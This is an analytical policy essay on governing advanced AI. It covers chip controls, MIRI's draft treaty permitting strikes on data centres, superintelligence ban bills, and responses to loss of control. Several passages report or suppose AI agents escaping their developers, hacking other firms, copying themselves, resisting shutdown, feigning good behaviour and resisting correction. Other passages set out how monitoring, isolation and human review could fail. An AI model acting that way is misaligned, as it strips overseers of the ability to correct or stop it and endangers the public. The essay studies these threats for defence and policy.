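The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2024) accepts part of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Both need scarce physical inputs, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's compute. But AI lacks the sharp division between civil and military work that nuclear programmes have. The comparison also fits chips much better than model weights.

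| | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a thief copy it? | No | No | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Can officials take it back? | Yes, if they find it | Yes, if they find it | Not once it is public |
| How much is dangerous? | About 25 kg for a bomb | Less each year, as methods improve | One copy |
| Everyday use | Small and closely regulated | Enormous | Enormous |

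Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that Washington could urge China to guard its AI chips, since neither country gains if terrorists get them. They see an encouraging precedent in the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure or destroy weapons and materials left over from the Soviet Union. In 1994, for example, American specialists flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for some two dozen bombs, out of Kazakhstan.

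The shared interest is real, but China's circumstances are very different from Kazakhstan's. Kazakhstan wanted to get rid of its uranium, and nobody there could use it once the aircraft had carried it away. China wants more chips, does not need American money to guard them, and has reason to suspect any American proposal for counting them. The programme's approach also has no equivalent for model weights, because removing one copy leaves the others in place.

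Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison altogether in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. One company in Taiwan dominates the production of advanced chips, but they expect China to catch up eventually, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. AI also has far more uses than nuclear technology, and its value rises gradually with its quality, whereas even the crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. Horowitz and Kahn prefer to build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for a technology that almost everyone uses.

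The argument is persuasive for states but less so for rogue actors. A cartel could still work against a terrorist group, which will not build its own chip industry, even if China eventually escapes it. Gradual improvement can also cross a threshold, such as the point at which a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, or an agent can survive without help from the person who released it. Standards bodies could make commercial AI safer, but they mainly influence people who want approval and would not stop somebody who meant to do harm.

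The nuclear record is weaker evidence for export controls than it seems. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that only nine countries have nuclear weapons mainly because most of the others weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided not to build them. Governments cannot count on every individual to make the same choice about AI, so keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors would depend more on controls than nuclear non-proliferation among states did.

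Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, proposes that society strengthen its defences during "adaptation buffers", the time between when a dangerous ability first appears in a leading model and when it spreads to everyone else. Horowitz and Kahn also think that export controls give governments time, and ask what governments will do with it. The disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is smaller than Toner's title suggests, since they call nonproliferation a temporary measure that gives governments time to protect infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

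The delay before open models match closed ones may be too short for the systems that need it most. If the delay is some months, the makers of a web browser can release several rounds of fixes for newly discovered flaws before attackers get a comparable model. But the operators of power and water systems may leave software unpatched for years, so they would need either a much longer delay or a government that made them repair their systems much faster.

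## Would a ban on superintelligence need the threat of force?

Chip controls and better security may keep dangerous AI from rogue actors for some months or years, but a ban on superintelligence is meant to last for decades and to bind governments and large companies too. Its supporters have to decide what to do about a country that refuses to join, or joins and cheats. Some think other countries should be ready to bomb that country's data centres.

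### From an essay to a draft treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued for backing a ban with force in TIME magazine in March 2023, shortly after the open letter that called for a six-month pause. His essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, urged governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips, cap the compute anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as methods improved. Armed forces would not be exempt. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

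Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objects that Eliezer Yudkowsky was asking readers to fear a hypothetical catastrophe more than the nuclear war his policy might cause. Whether that request is unreasonable depends on the probabilities. Suppose an airstrike on a data centre has a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, and nuclear war is a tenth as bad as human extinction. Even if the strike would completely remove the danger from the data centre, it is worth the risk only if the data centre has more than a 1 in 200 chance of causing extinction. Someone could take the risk of extinction seriously and still doubt that any single data centre was that dangerous.

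A commenter on a forum copy of the essay raised a different objection, that Yudkowsky would attack even countries that had signed nothing and so had broken no promise.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty of fifteen articles, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. The treaty includes sabotage and military strikes, although David Abecassis questioned whether sabotage could deter anyone in his critique of MAIM. The drafters concede that governments lack the political will to adopt the treaty, and offer it as a goal to work towards.

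### What members would give up

The United States and China would lead the coalition and at first be the only members of its Executive Council. The council would act by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the technical body that ran the agreement day to day. Other countries could recommend amendments, but only the council could adopt them. Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because most advanced AI development happens in these two countries and a small council can change the rules quickly. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could follow the agreement without signing it, just as it accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

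Members would promise never to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can predict before training whether a model will have that ability, so the limits apply to the amount of computation in a training run, measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. The table shows how long 16 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take to reach each limit.

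| Training run | Rule | 16 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^22 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it | 7 days | Under 2 minutes |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, if it modifies a model that predates the agreement | Banned | 73 days | 17 minutes |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | 2 years | Under 3 hours |

These limits are low. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the proposed maximum, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Under the proposal, people could keep using those models but could not retrain them heavily. Scher and colleagues wanted a wide margin because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods will produce more capable systems with the same amount.

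Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building that inspectors could enter. Members would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. This deadline looks unrealistic, because the proposal's appendix suggests that finding and registering the smallest ones would take until the second year. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, but would have to switch them off if inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to non-members.

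The draft also restricts research on more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked in the restricted fields, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent for secrecy. It made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it.

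A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. The drafters found no ready precedent for that condition. The ban would last until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence.

### When members could attack

Article XII lets a member take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is breaking the limits to build superintelligence or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, a member would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would also have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. It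 could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate against an action that met these conditions.

This is much more careful than the proposal in TIME, but the safeguards have gaps. One member could decide on its own to attack, and the Executive Council would review the decision only afterwards. Since the council needs consensus, either the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

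The draft also treats anyone who breaks the training limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence. That would include a company that secretly repeated DeepSeek's V3 training run, even though anyone can already download the model. The requirement that force be necessary and proportionate should rule out an airstrike in such a case, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether a strike met that requirement.

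Inspections have a similar flaw, because the council would have to approve each one unanimously. A member that suspected cheating could request a "challenge inspection", and the host country would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors, but China or the United States could veto any inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which was the model for this rule, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its own council votes to stop it. A veto would at least be a warning, and both countries would still have their own spies and satellites.

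### How the draft differs from MAIM

| | MAIM | The MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden? | An intelligence recursion or other bid for dominance | Large training runs, undeclared chip clusters and research into better general-purpose AI |
| When does intervention come? | When a rival thinks a dangerous project is under way | On credible evidence of a violation or an imminent one, normally after sanctions |
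| Who decides? | Each rival for itself | Any member, with a later review by the United States and China |
| What reassures a state that complies? | An expectation that rivals will spare its ordinary AI | Inspections of other members, access to chips and written limits on attacks |

Violations of the draft's red lines would be much easier to detect than violations of MAIM's, because inspectors can count chips. The draft also suits a state that fears loss of control, because it would stop developers in that state and its allies as well as in rival states. Under MAIM, a government could sabotage a foreign project attempting recursive self-improvement and then start one at home.

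The draft would also better reassure a state that complied, since that state could check on the others and would know the rules for any attack. The United States and China would benefit most because they would permanently judge cases involving themselves. A smaller country would accept limits that those two governments could change without its consent.

The promise not to retaliate is the hardest to believe, because it would require an American president to accept a Chinese strike on an American data centre, provided that China had followed the procedure. MAIM requires similar tolerance, but states don't have to declare it.

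### Would states sign, and would they cheat?

Governments want the abilities that the agreement would forbid. In September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and rejected any "globalist scheme to control" it. He was using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. Scher and colleagues argue that leaders would act if they understood the danger, because even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should persuade them. They expect other countries to follow the United States and China in return for security and access to chips, or under pressure from sanctions. This is plausible for countries that depend on imported chips. But it assumes that the United States and China already agree about the danger, and getting them to agree is the hardest part.

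The drafters suggest reaching that agreement in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips. They would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems each year, and warn each other before very large training runs. In the third stage, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The formal agreement would come fourth, followed by years of work on safety and, if that work succeeded, superintelligence. Arms control has often developed this way, but the drafters also argue that every delay makes AI harder to monitor, so an agreement reached this slowly may no longer work.

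Countries could also cheat. The drafters think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could exceed the limit of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days but would need more than three years for a run a hundred times larger, so the low limit gives inspectors time to find the site. The drafters also count on whistleblowers, and member countries would offer them asylum. They accept that a secret project might still succeed, and that leaders might have to choose between tolerating that risk and abandoning the agreement so that they can build superintelligence first.

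Better algorithms would weaken the limits even if nobody hid any chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run small enough to need no permission could match one that is banned today. If the research restrictions held efficiency gains to 10 per cent a year, this would take about 48 years. A ban intended to last for decades therefore depends heavily on restricting research, which is much harder to monitor than chips. Even then, a single discovery could undo years of restraint, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

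AI systems may already be able to do some of the forbidden research. In August 2025 the drafters judged that it was not obvious that existing models could speed up AI development much just by running. By November 2026 OpenAI's agents could do many of its shorter research tasks without help. The draft lets people keep running old models, so inspectors would now have to monitor what those models do as well as the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem and said it would require more invasive controls.

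Such monitoring would give governments a lot of power over researchers. The drafters answer that the present course is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That is a strong reply if somebody would otherwise soon build a controllable superintelligence, but if superintelligence is far off, the agreement would bring intrusive surveillance now to prevent a dictatorship that might never come.

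The ban would also delay whatever good a more capable AI could do, and the United States would give up its lead. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above the normal training limit. These would preserve much of the benefit of specialised AI, but would not replace discoveries that only a more capable general-purpose model could make. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because they think the risk of extinction is far too high, but a government that put the risk at 0.1 per cent might reasonably refuse to accept it.

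### What enforcement has required before

The United States proposed a similar ban on nuclear weapons in June 1946, when it was the only country that had them. Under the plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the mines. Violators would face swift punishment, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

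Baruch had added the punishments to an earlier American plan. Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind that plan, thought they would add nothing useful and would almost certainly put off the Soviets. The MIRI draft avoids this quarrel by letting both leading powers keep a veto. The veto makes it easier for them to sign, but it also means the agreement's own council could not enforce it against either of them.

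The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 succeeded for many years without a provision for force. The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Inspectors visited bases and, for thirteen years, watched the gates of a former missile factory in each country, where they could weigh vehicles and x-ray some of them. If one side cheated, the other could withdraw and build missiles again. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of developing a banned missile once inspections had ended.

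That remedy worked because a few illegal missiles would not have decided the Cold War, so the other side had time to respond to cheating. Yudkowsky and the MIRI drafters want force available because they think a single superintelligence could be fatal. But most cheating would happen well before anyone built one. If China discovered an illegal training run in America, it could resume its own work. If both countries feared losing control, the prospect of a renewed race would give them a reason to comply.

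Force could also damage the inspections it was meant to support. The precedents cited by Scher and colleagues include the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998, after Iraq had obstructed UN weapons inspectors. The inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years.

A ban led by the United States and China could probably work between them without an explicit threat of force, because neither could safely bomb the other anyway. The threat would matter more against a third country that rejected the ban, but that country would struggle to get enough advanced chips if both powers refused to supply them. Force would be most useful against a country that had already stockpiled chips, so there is good reason to start tracking chips early.

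### Would a strike be legal?

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force to deal with a threat to international peace. Under Article 51, a state can also defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", but training an AI model in a data centre is not an armed attack.

Many governments accept that a state may also act against an imminent attack. The usual test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, argued that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers disagree about how literally to apply this to modern weapons, but most consider preventive force illegal. A strike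 on a foreign chip cluster that might produce a dangerous model years later would be preventive. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's raid on Osirak.

Scher and colleagues base Protective Actions on Article 51, arguing that superintelligence could arrive so quickly and do so much harm that states might have to act in advance. This stretches the idea of imminence. Loss of control also stretches the idea of an armed attack, because a careless government would not be planning an attack, unlike one that meant to conquer its neighbours with AI.

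International law has a separate defence of necessity, which can excuse an otherwise illegal act taken to prevent a grave and imminent danger. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that had run aground in international waters, to burn off oil that was polluting the English coast. Nobody protested, but the ship was an abandoned wreck, unlike a working data centre on foreign soil. Necessity also does not excuse aggression against another state.

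The draft's low limits make the legal problem worse. Somebody who exceeds a limit of 16 chips or 10^24 FLOP may be years away from doing any harm, so a state that intervenes at that point has a weaker claim that the danger is imminent.

Signatories could partly solve this by consenting to intervention in advance. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide. But the Union's members decide together, whereas the MIRI draft would let a single country act alone. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of a country that never signed it, so the legal basis is weakest in Yudkowsky's original case, a data centre outside the agreement.

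The Security Council could authorise a strike on such a country if it decided that uncontrolled AI threatened international peace. This would require nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. If the United States and China backed the ban, they might well win a vote against a small state, but either could veto the use of force against itself.

Governments sometimes use force without a good legal case. The United States claimed self-defence when it bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and many international lawyers rejected that claim. Legal doubt would still do more harm to a ban than to a covert sabotage campaign, because a ban depends on persuading countries to join.

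### Proposals for a ban in 2026

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, gave the idea much wider support. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that developers could do so safely and controllably. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised the statement, also released the poll in which most Americans wanted superintelligence to wait for proof of safety. Only 5 per cent favoured fast, unregulated development. These results don't show that Americans would support bombing a foreign data centre to enforce a ban.

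In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and promote an international ban, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. The bill also provides for powers to monitor and restrict AI, according to ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. It covers precursors to superintelligence and negotiations on an international agreement as well, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

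More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government declined to back the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Without its backing the bill is unlikely to pass, since bills from individual MPs very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). In October, Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, called for binding rules on advanced AI and an international agreement (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*). In November he was preparing to lead the first Commons debate on the subject, according to Davies (2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

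In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. In his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he cited the summer's escapes by AI agents. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

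Their definition of superintelligence is much broader than MIRI's. It includes AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On a strict reading, that might cover models already in use. According to Roll Call, the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people.

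Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but that it faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal with China, preferred "a more measured approach".

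Abroad, Sanders and Casar would rely on international agreements, cooperation with allies, and export controls. Their summary of the bill does not mention military force. Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Export controls could slow a foreign developer that needed American chips, but would do much less to stop one that already had them.

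## What can a government do about loss of control at home?

A government can make AI projects in its own country safer, and plan for an AI escaping control, without anyone else's permission. Gruetzemacher (2026) observes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that work on loss of control deals almost exclusively with alignment and prevention, which leaves officials with little guidance on what to do once an AI has escaped.

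### Safeguards for automated research

Hendrycks and colleagues advise against starting an intelligence recursion for now. They think a project that went ahead anyway could reduce the danger by combining several safeguards, all of which would slow the project down.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping the model | Make the AI more honest, readier to defer to people and less able to hack | Developers must repeat the training and tests for each generation |
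| Isolation | Keep the AI on machines with no outside connection, so that it cannot copy itself elsewhere | Testing the barriers takes time and chips, and researchers lose easy access to outside data |
| Monitoring | Use other AIs and lie detectors to look for deception or suspicious code | The monitors use chips that could be doing research |
| Human review | Have people check code and decisions before work continues | Research slows towards human speed |

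Developers shape a model mostly by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that this may only teach an AI to appear well behaved, so they would also adjust its internal activity directly. They suggest that a citizens' assembly could choose the values developers aim for. But an AI might agree with the assembly about every policy and still resist correction, and accepting correction matters more for keeping control than having the right opinions does.

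Human review is the safeguard that takes the most people or time. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a recursion that does the work of about a million people. If a reviewer can check work ten times as fast as a person could produce it, the project needs 100,000 reviewers. With only 1,000, it must slow down a hundredfold or leave 99 per cent of the work unread. AI monitors could pick out the 1 per cent that most needs human review, but the project's safety would then depend on the monitors.

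Even with all these safeguards, Hendrycks and colleagues call losing control the default in a full-speed recursion. The safeguards would have to improve as fast as the AIs they restrain, so AIs would have to do much of the research on them. Small risks also add up over many generations of AI. Suppose a recursion runs through 50 generations and nobody can regain control after losing it. If the safeguards have a 1 per cent chance of failing in each generation, the project has about a 40 per cent chance of losing control. If they have a 5 per cent chance, that rises to 92 per cent. On these assumptions, losing control is more likely than not once the failure rate passes about 1.4 per cent per generation, but nobody knows what the rate would be.

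Stopping to inspect each generation of AI should lower the risk of losing control. But a month's inspection between generations would add about four years to the project, and a government that thought its rival was a year behind would be very reluctant to wait that long. The government could still require the same safeguards of every developer in the country, so that careful companies did not lose to careless ones. These rules would also have to cover its own military laboratories, where secrecy makes independent inspection hardest. None of this would remove the pressure from foreign rivals, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage to prevent a recursion.

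### Duties, identifiers and limits on delegation

Gradual dependence on AI needs other remedies, because it can happen while every system does what its owner wants. Hendrycks and colleagues would give AI agents legal duties modelled on those people already have. An agent would have to be loyal to its user and open with them, and it would owe the public reasonable care, meaning the caution a sensible person would show in the same situation. It also could not knowingly say anything false. This rule is stricter than the one most people live under, but Hendrycks and colleagues think it is fair because testers can check an AI's honesty more easily than a person's.

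These duties could fill a gap that the hacking incidents of 2026 exposed. Many laws depend on the offender's intent, and a company can truthfully say that nobody there wanted its agent to break into another firm. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, consumer protection rules or a new federal law against such companies. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that the law focus on preventing the harmful act, since an AI's intent is hard to determine.

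A victim also has to find out whose agent did the damage. Hendrycks and colleagues propose giving each agent an identifier that ties it to a person or a human-run organisation. Agents would normally refuse to trade with any agent that lacked one. Insurers could cover losses, and other services could keep records of an agent's past behaviour or block its risky actions. An escaped agent might have no valid identifier, and it would then struggle to rent servers or earn money if enough businesses insisted on one. One careless cloud company would weaken the scheme considerably. Hendrycks and colleagues would also postpone any decision to give AIs rights. An agent that could own property could pay for copies of itself, and copying an AI takes seconds.

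These rules would make agents more trustworthy, but they could also speed up the dependence they are supposed to prevent. Suppose a company saves $100 each time an AI makes a decision instead of a manager, but loses an average of $150 through the AI's mistakes and conflicts of interest. The company would keep the manager. If legal duties cut the average loss to $20, the company and its competitors would hand the decision to AI. Relying on the AI forecasts that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend to leaders would be another form of dependence.

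A rule that slows all competitors equally deals with the pressure more directly. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, regulators introduced automatic pauses in trading of individual shares whose prices moved too sharply. A firm that paused alone would have lost money to faster ones, but the rule made every firm stop. A government could similarly require power companies and banks to keep enough trained staff to run essential services without AI, and to practise doing so. The staff would cost money, and companies facing foreign competitors would complain, but the requirement would keep the off switch usable, which the duties of care and loyalty do not do.

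Armed forces cannot make an enemy follow the same rules. Hendrycks and colleagues would therefore settle for requiring human approval of severe or escalatory attacks, but not of every minor engagement. This limit is sensible, since such attacks are rare enough that a few minutes' delay usually does little harm.

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues focus on where people deploy an AI, what tools it can use and what it has permission to do. A ministry can decide today that no AI may change a power station's settings on its own, even if nobody yet knows whether the AI is trustworthy. Without such limits, Stix and colleagues expect society to drift into a state of vulnerability, in which AI systems have the means to cause a disaster and a malfunction or a bad goal would be enough to set one off. Limits on permissions are probably the most practical of the domestic proposals.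 Like the others, they will come under commercial pressure, because each new permission makes an AI more useful.

### An agent that never finishes

CNAS's *Sovereign Agents*, by Ben Hayum with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers, is about AI that has already left human control. Hermes (2026) summarises its argument in *Guilty On Two Counts*, an AI-written blog post. A "persistent" agent runs outside human control but still pursues a fixed task, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. A "sovereign" agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. To be minimally sovereign, it must keep itself running on some computer and be able to revise its own goals. It becomes harder to stop as it gains five further abilities: acquiring resources, spreading copies, coordinating them, resisting shutdown and improving itself.

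The distinction matters for planning a response because a persistent agent may stop when it finishes its task or finds the task impossible, and investigators who know the task can guess where it will go next. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) describes the larger worry as agents that never stop. CNAS says that if such agents are not possible already, "they will be soon", but does not claim to have found one.

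According to Hermes, CNAS wants AI companies to test for these abilities and report incidents. It also wants developers and government agencies to work together to build isolated test sites and kill switches, and it would make people who release sovereign agents liable for the harm those agents cause. Liability should make companies more careful, but someone who releases an agent anonymously may never be taken to court. A company that fears a ruinous lawsuit also has a reason to delay calling for help.

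CNAS would model the response on the Conficker Working Group, which was formed to fight a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008. Microsoft, security firms and the organisations that manage internet addresses worked together to block the addresses where the worm checked for instructions. This largely kept its makers from using the infected machines, but millions of computers stayed infected for years. An agent that carries its own model weights would not need outside instructions, but it would need powerful servers, which are much scarcer than home computers and mostly belong to companies that governments can contact. A separate CNAS commentary, described in EconoTimes' *Uncontrolled AI Cyberattacks Pose Threat to U.S. Security, Analysts Warn* (2026), recommends mapping those servers worldwide in advance and setting up a dedicated FBI unit to detect and stop uncontrolled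 AI.

Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* treats self-sustaining agents as inevitable whatever governments ban, and suggests that people may need more open models to defend themselves, and even a kind of symbiosis with the agents. If such agents are inevitable, governments have good reason to prepare for them, but prevention would still be worthwhile. A hundred weak agents would be much easier to deal with than a million strong ones, and policy could still affect how many there are and how strong they become.

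### What could people switch off?

The mildest responses have to come first. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures for an AI that has spread around the world and threatens catastrophe. The table lists them alongside more ordinary steps.

| Response | What it could achieve | What it would damage | When it would have to happen |
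|---|---|---|---|
| The developer stops the model | Ends the incident if no copy has left | The developer's business, and customers who rely on the model | Before the first copy leaves |
| Cloud companies suspend accounts and isolate servers | Removes copies they can identify | Innocent customers on the same machines | Within hours or days, while copies are few |
| A country disconnects from the internet | Slows spread across its border | Payments, hospitals and the responders' own communications | Before copies are established on both sides |
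| All countries shut down the internet | Stops copies from spreading or communicating online | Most of the world economy | Before the AI can survive offline |
| Specialised AI hunts the rogue one | Finds copies faster than people could | Any system the hunter damages by mistake | After months or years of preparation |
| Nuclear explosions at high altitude | Might disable electronics over a wide area | Power grids, satellites and the people who depend on them | Only if everything else has failed |

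A single government can disconnect its own country from the internet. Egypt's government did this for five days in January 2011 by ordering a few internet providers to shut down. The OECD put the direct cost at about $90 million. For a global shutdown, Vermeer considers interfering with the gateway protocols that let separate networks exchange traffic, but the number of cables and the built-in redundancy could make disconnection practically impossible, according to 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI*. Recovery would also be difficult. When Facebook accidentally withdrew its own network from the internet for about six hours in October 2021, its engineers lost many of the tools they needed to repair it.

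Even a perfect shutdown would leave each copy running on its own server. People would have to find and clean all those servers before reconnecting.

A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics. When the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb 250 miles above the Pacific in 1962, the pulse knocked out street lights in Hawaii, and radiation from the test crippled several satellites. An explosion at that height has a direct line of sight to only about 3 per cent of the Earth's surface, so covering just the land would take at least ten. Other nuclear powers would see the missiles launch without knowing their purpose. The pulse might also wreck the power grid while leaving chips inside well-shielded buildings undamaged.

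Specialised AI would do less direct harm if it worked. But a program able to pursue a rogue AI through the world's networks would need wide access and considerable independence, so its makers could lose control of it too. They would have to build and test it well before the emergency.

Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". In the second kind, only earlier investment in resilience could help, by limiting what the AI can reach. Backup controls for water and electricity, and communications that do not depend on the internet, would help in both kinds of incident and against human attackers. They are a much better use of money than a plan to explode nuclear weapons over the country's own data centres.

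### One agent, five countries

Suppose an American company's agent copies itself to servers in the United States, Germany, Brazil, India and China. It starts with ten copies, and each copy makes one more every day. There would be 80 copies after three days and more than 10,000 after ten, although a shortage of suitable servers would probably slow the growth before then.

A victim could easily notice a loss of control before the AI company does. In July 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous attack days before OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. A cloud company might see only an unusual bill, and a hospital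 only a slow network. Somebody has to put these reports together and decide whether they amount to an emergency. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for that decision, and no agreement on which warning signs matter most, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*.

The authority to shut down copies of the AI is just as scattered. The developer can stop its own machines, and cloud companies can suspend accounts under their contracts. For hijacked servers, the FBI could seek a warrant, as it did in 2021, when a judge let it remove hackers' tools from hundreds of American computers running Microsoft's email software without first asking each owner. Such a warrant would have no force in India, and American officials who deleted copies there without permission would be hacking Indian computers during an emergency.

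So they have to call people. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, gives its members contacts who are available day and night. Germany and Brazil belong to it, but India and China do not, and it is meant to help investigators preserve evidence and trace suspects, so it may not get a server switched off quickly. China's national emergency response plan of February 2025 does list AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The United States and China also agreed in 2015 to set up a hotline on cybercrime, but either side could refuse to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart.

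A partial response may fail completely. Suppose that 80 copies of the agent are running after three days, and that each day from then on the five governments together remove 60 per cent of the copies while the rest double. After about 20 days of this, one copy is left. If the governments remove only 40 per cent a day, there are about 3,000 copies by then. One country that refused to act could keep the agent running, since any surviving copy could start multiplying again.

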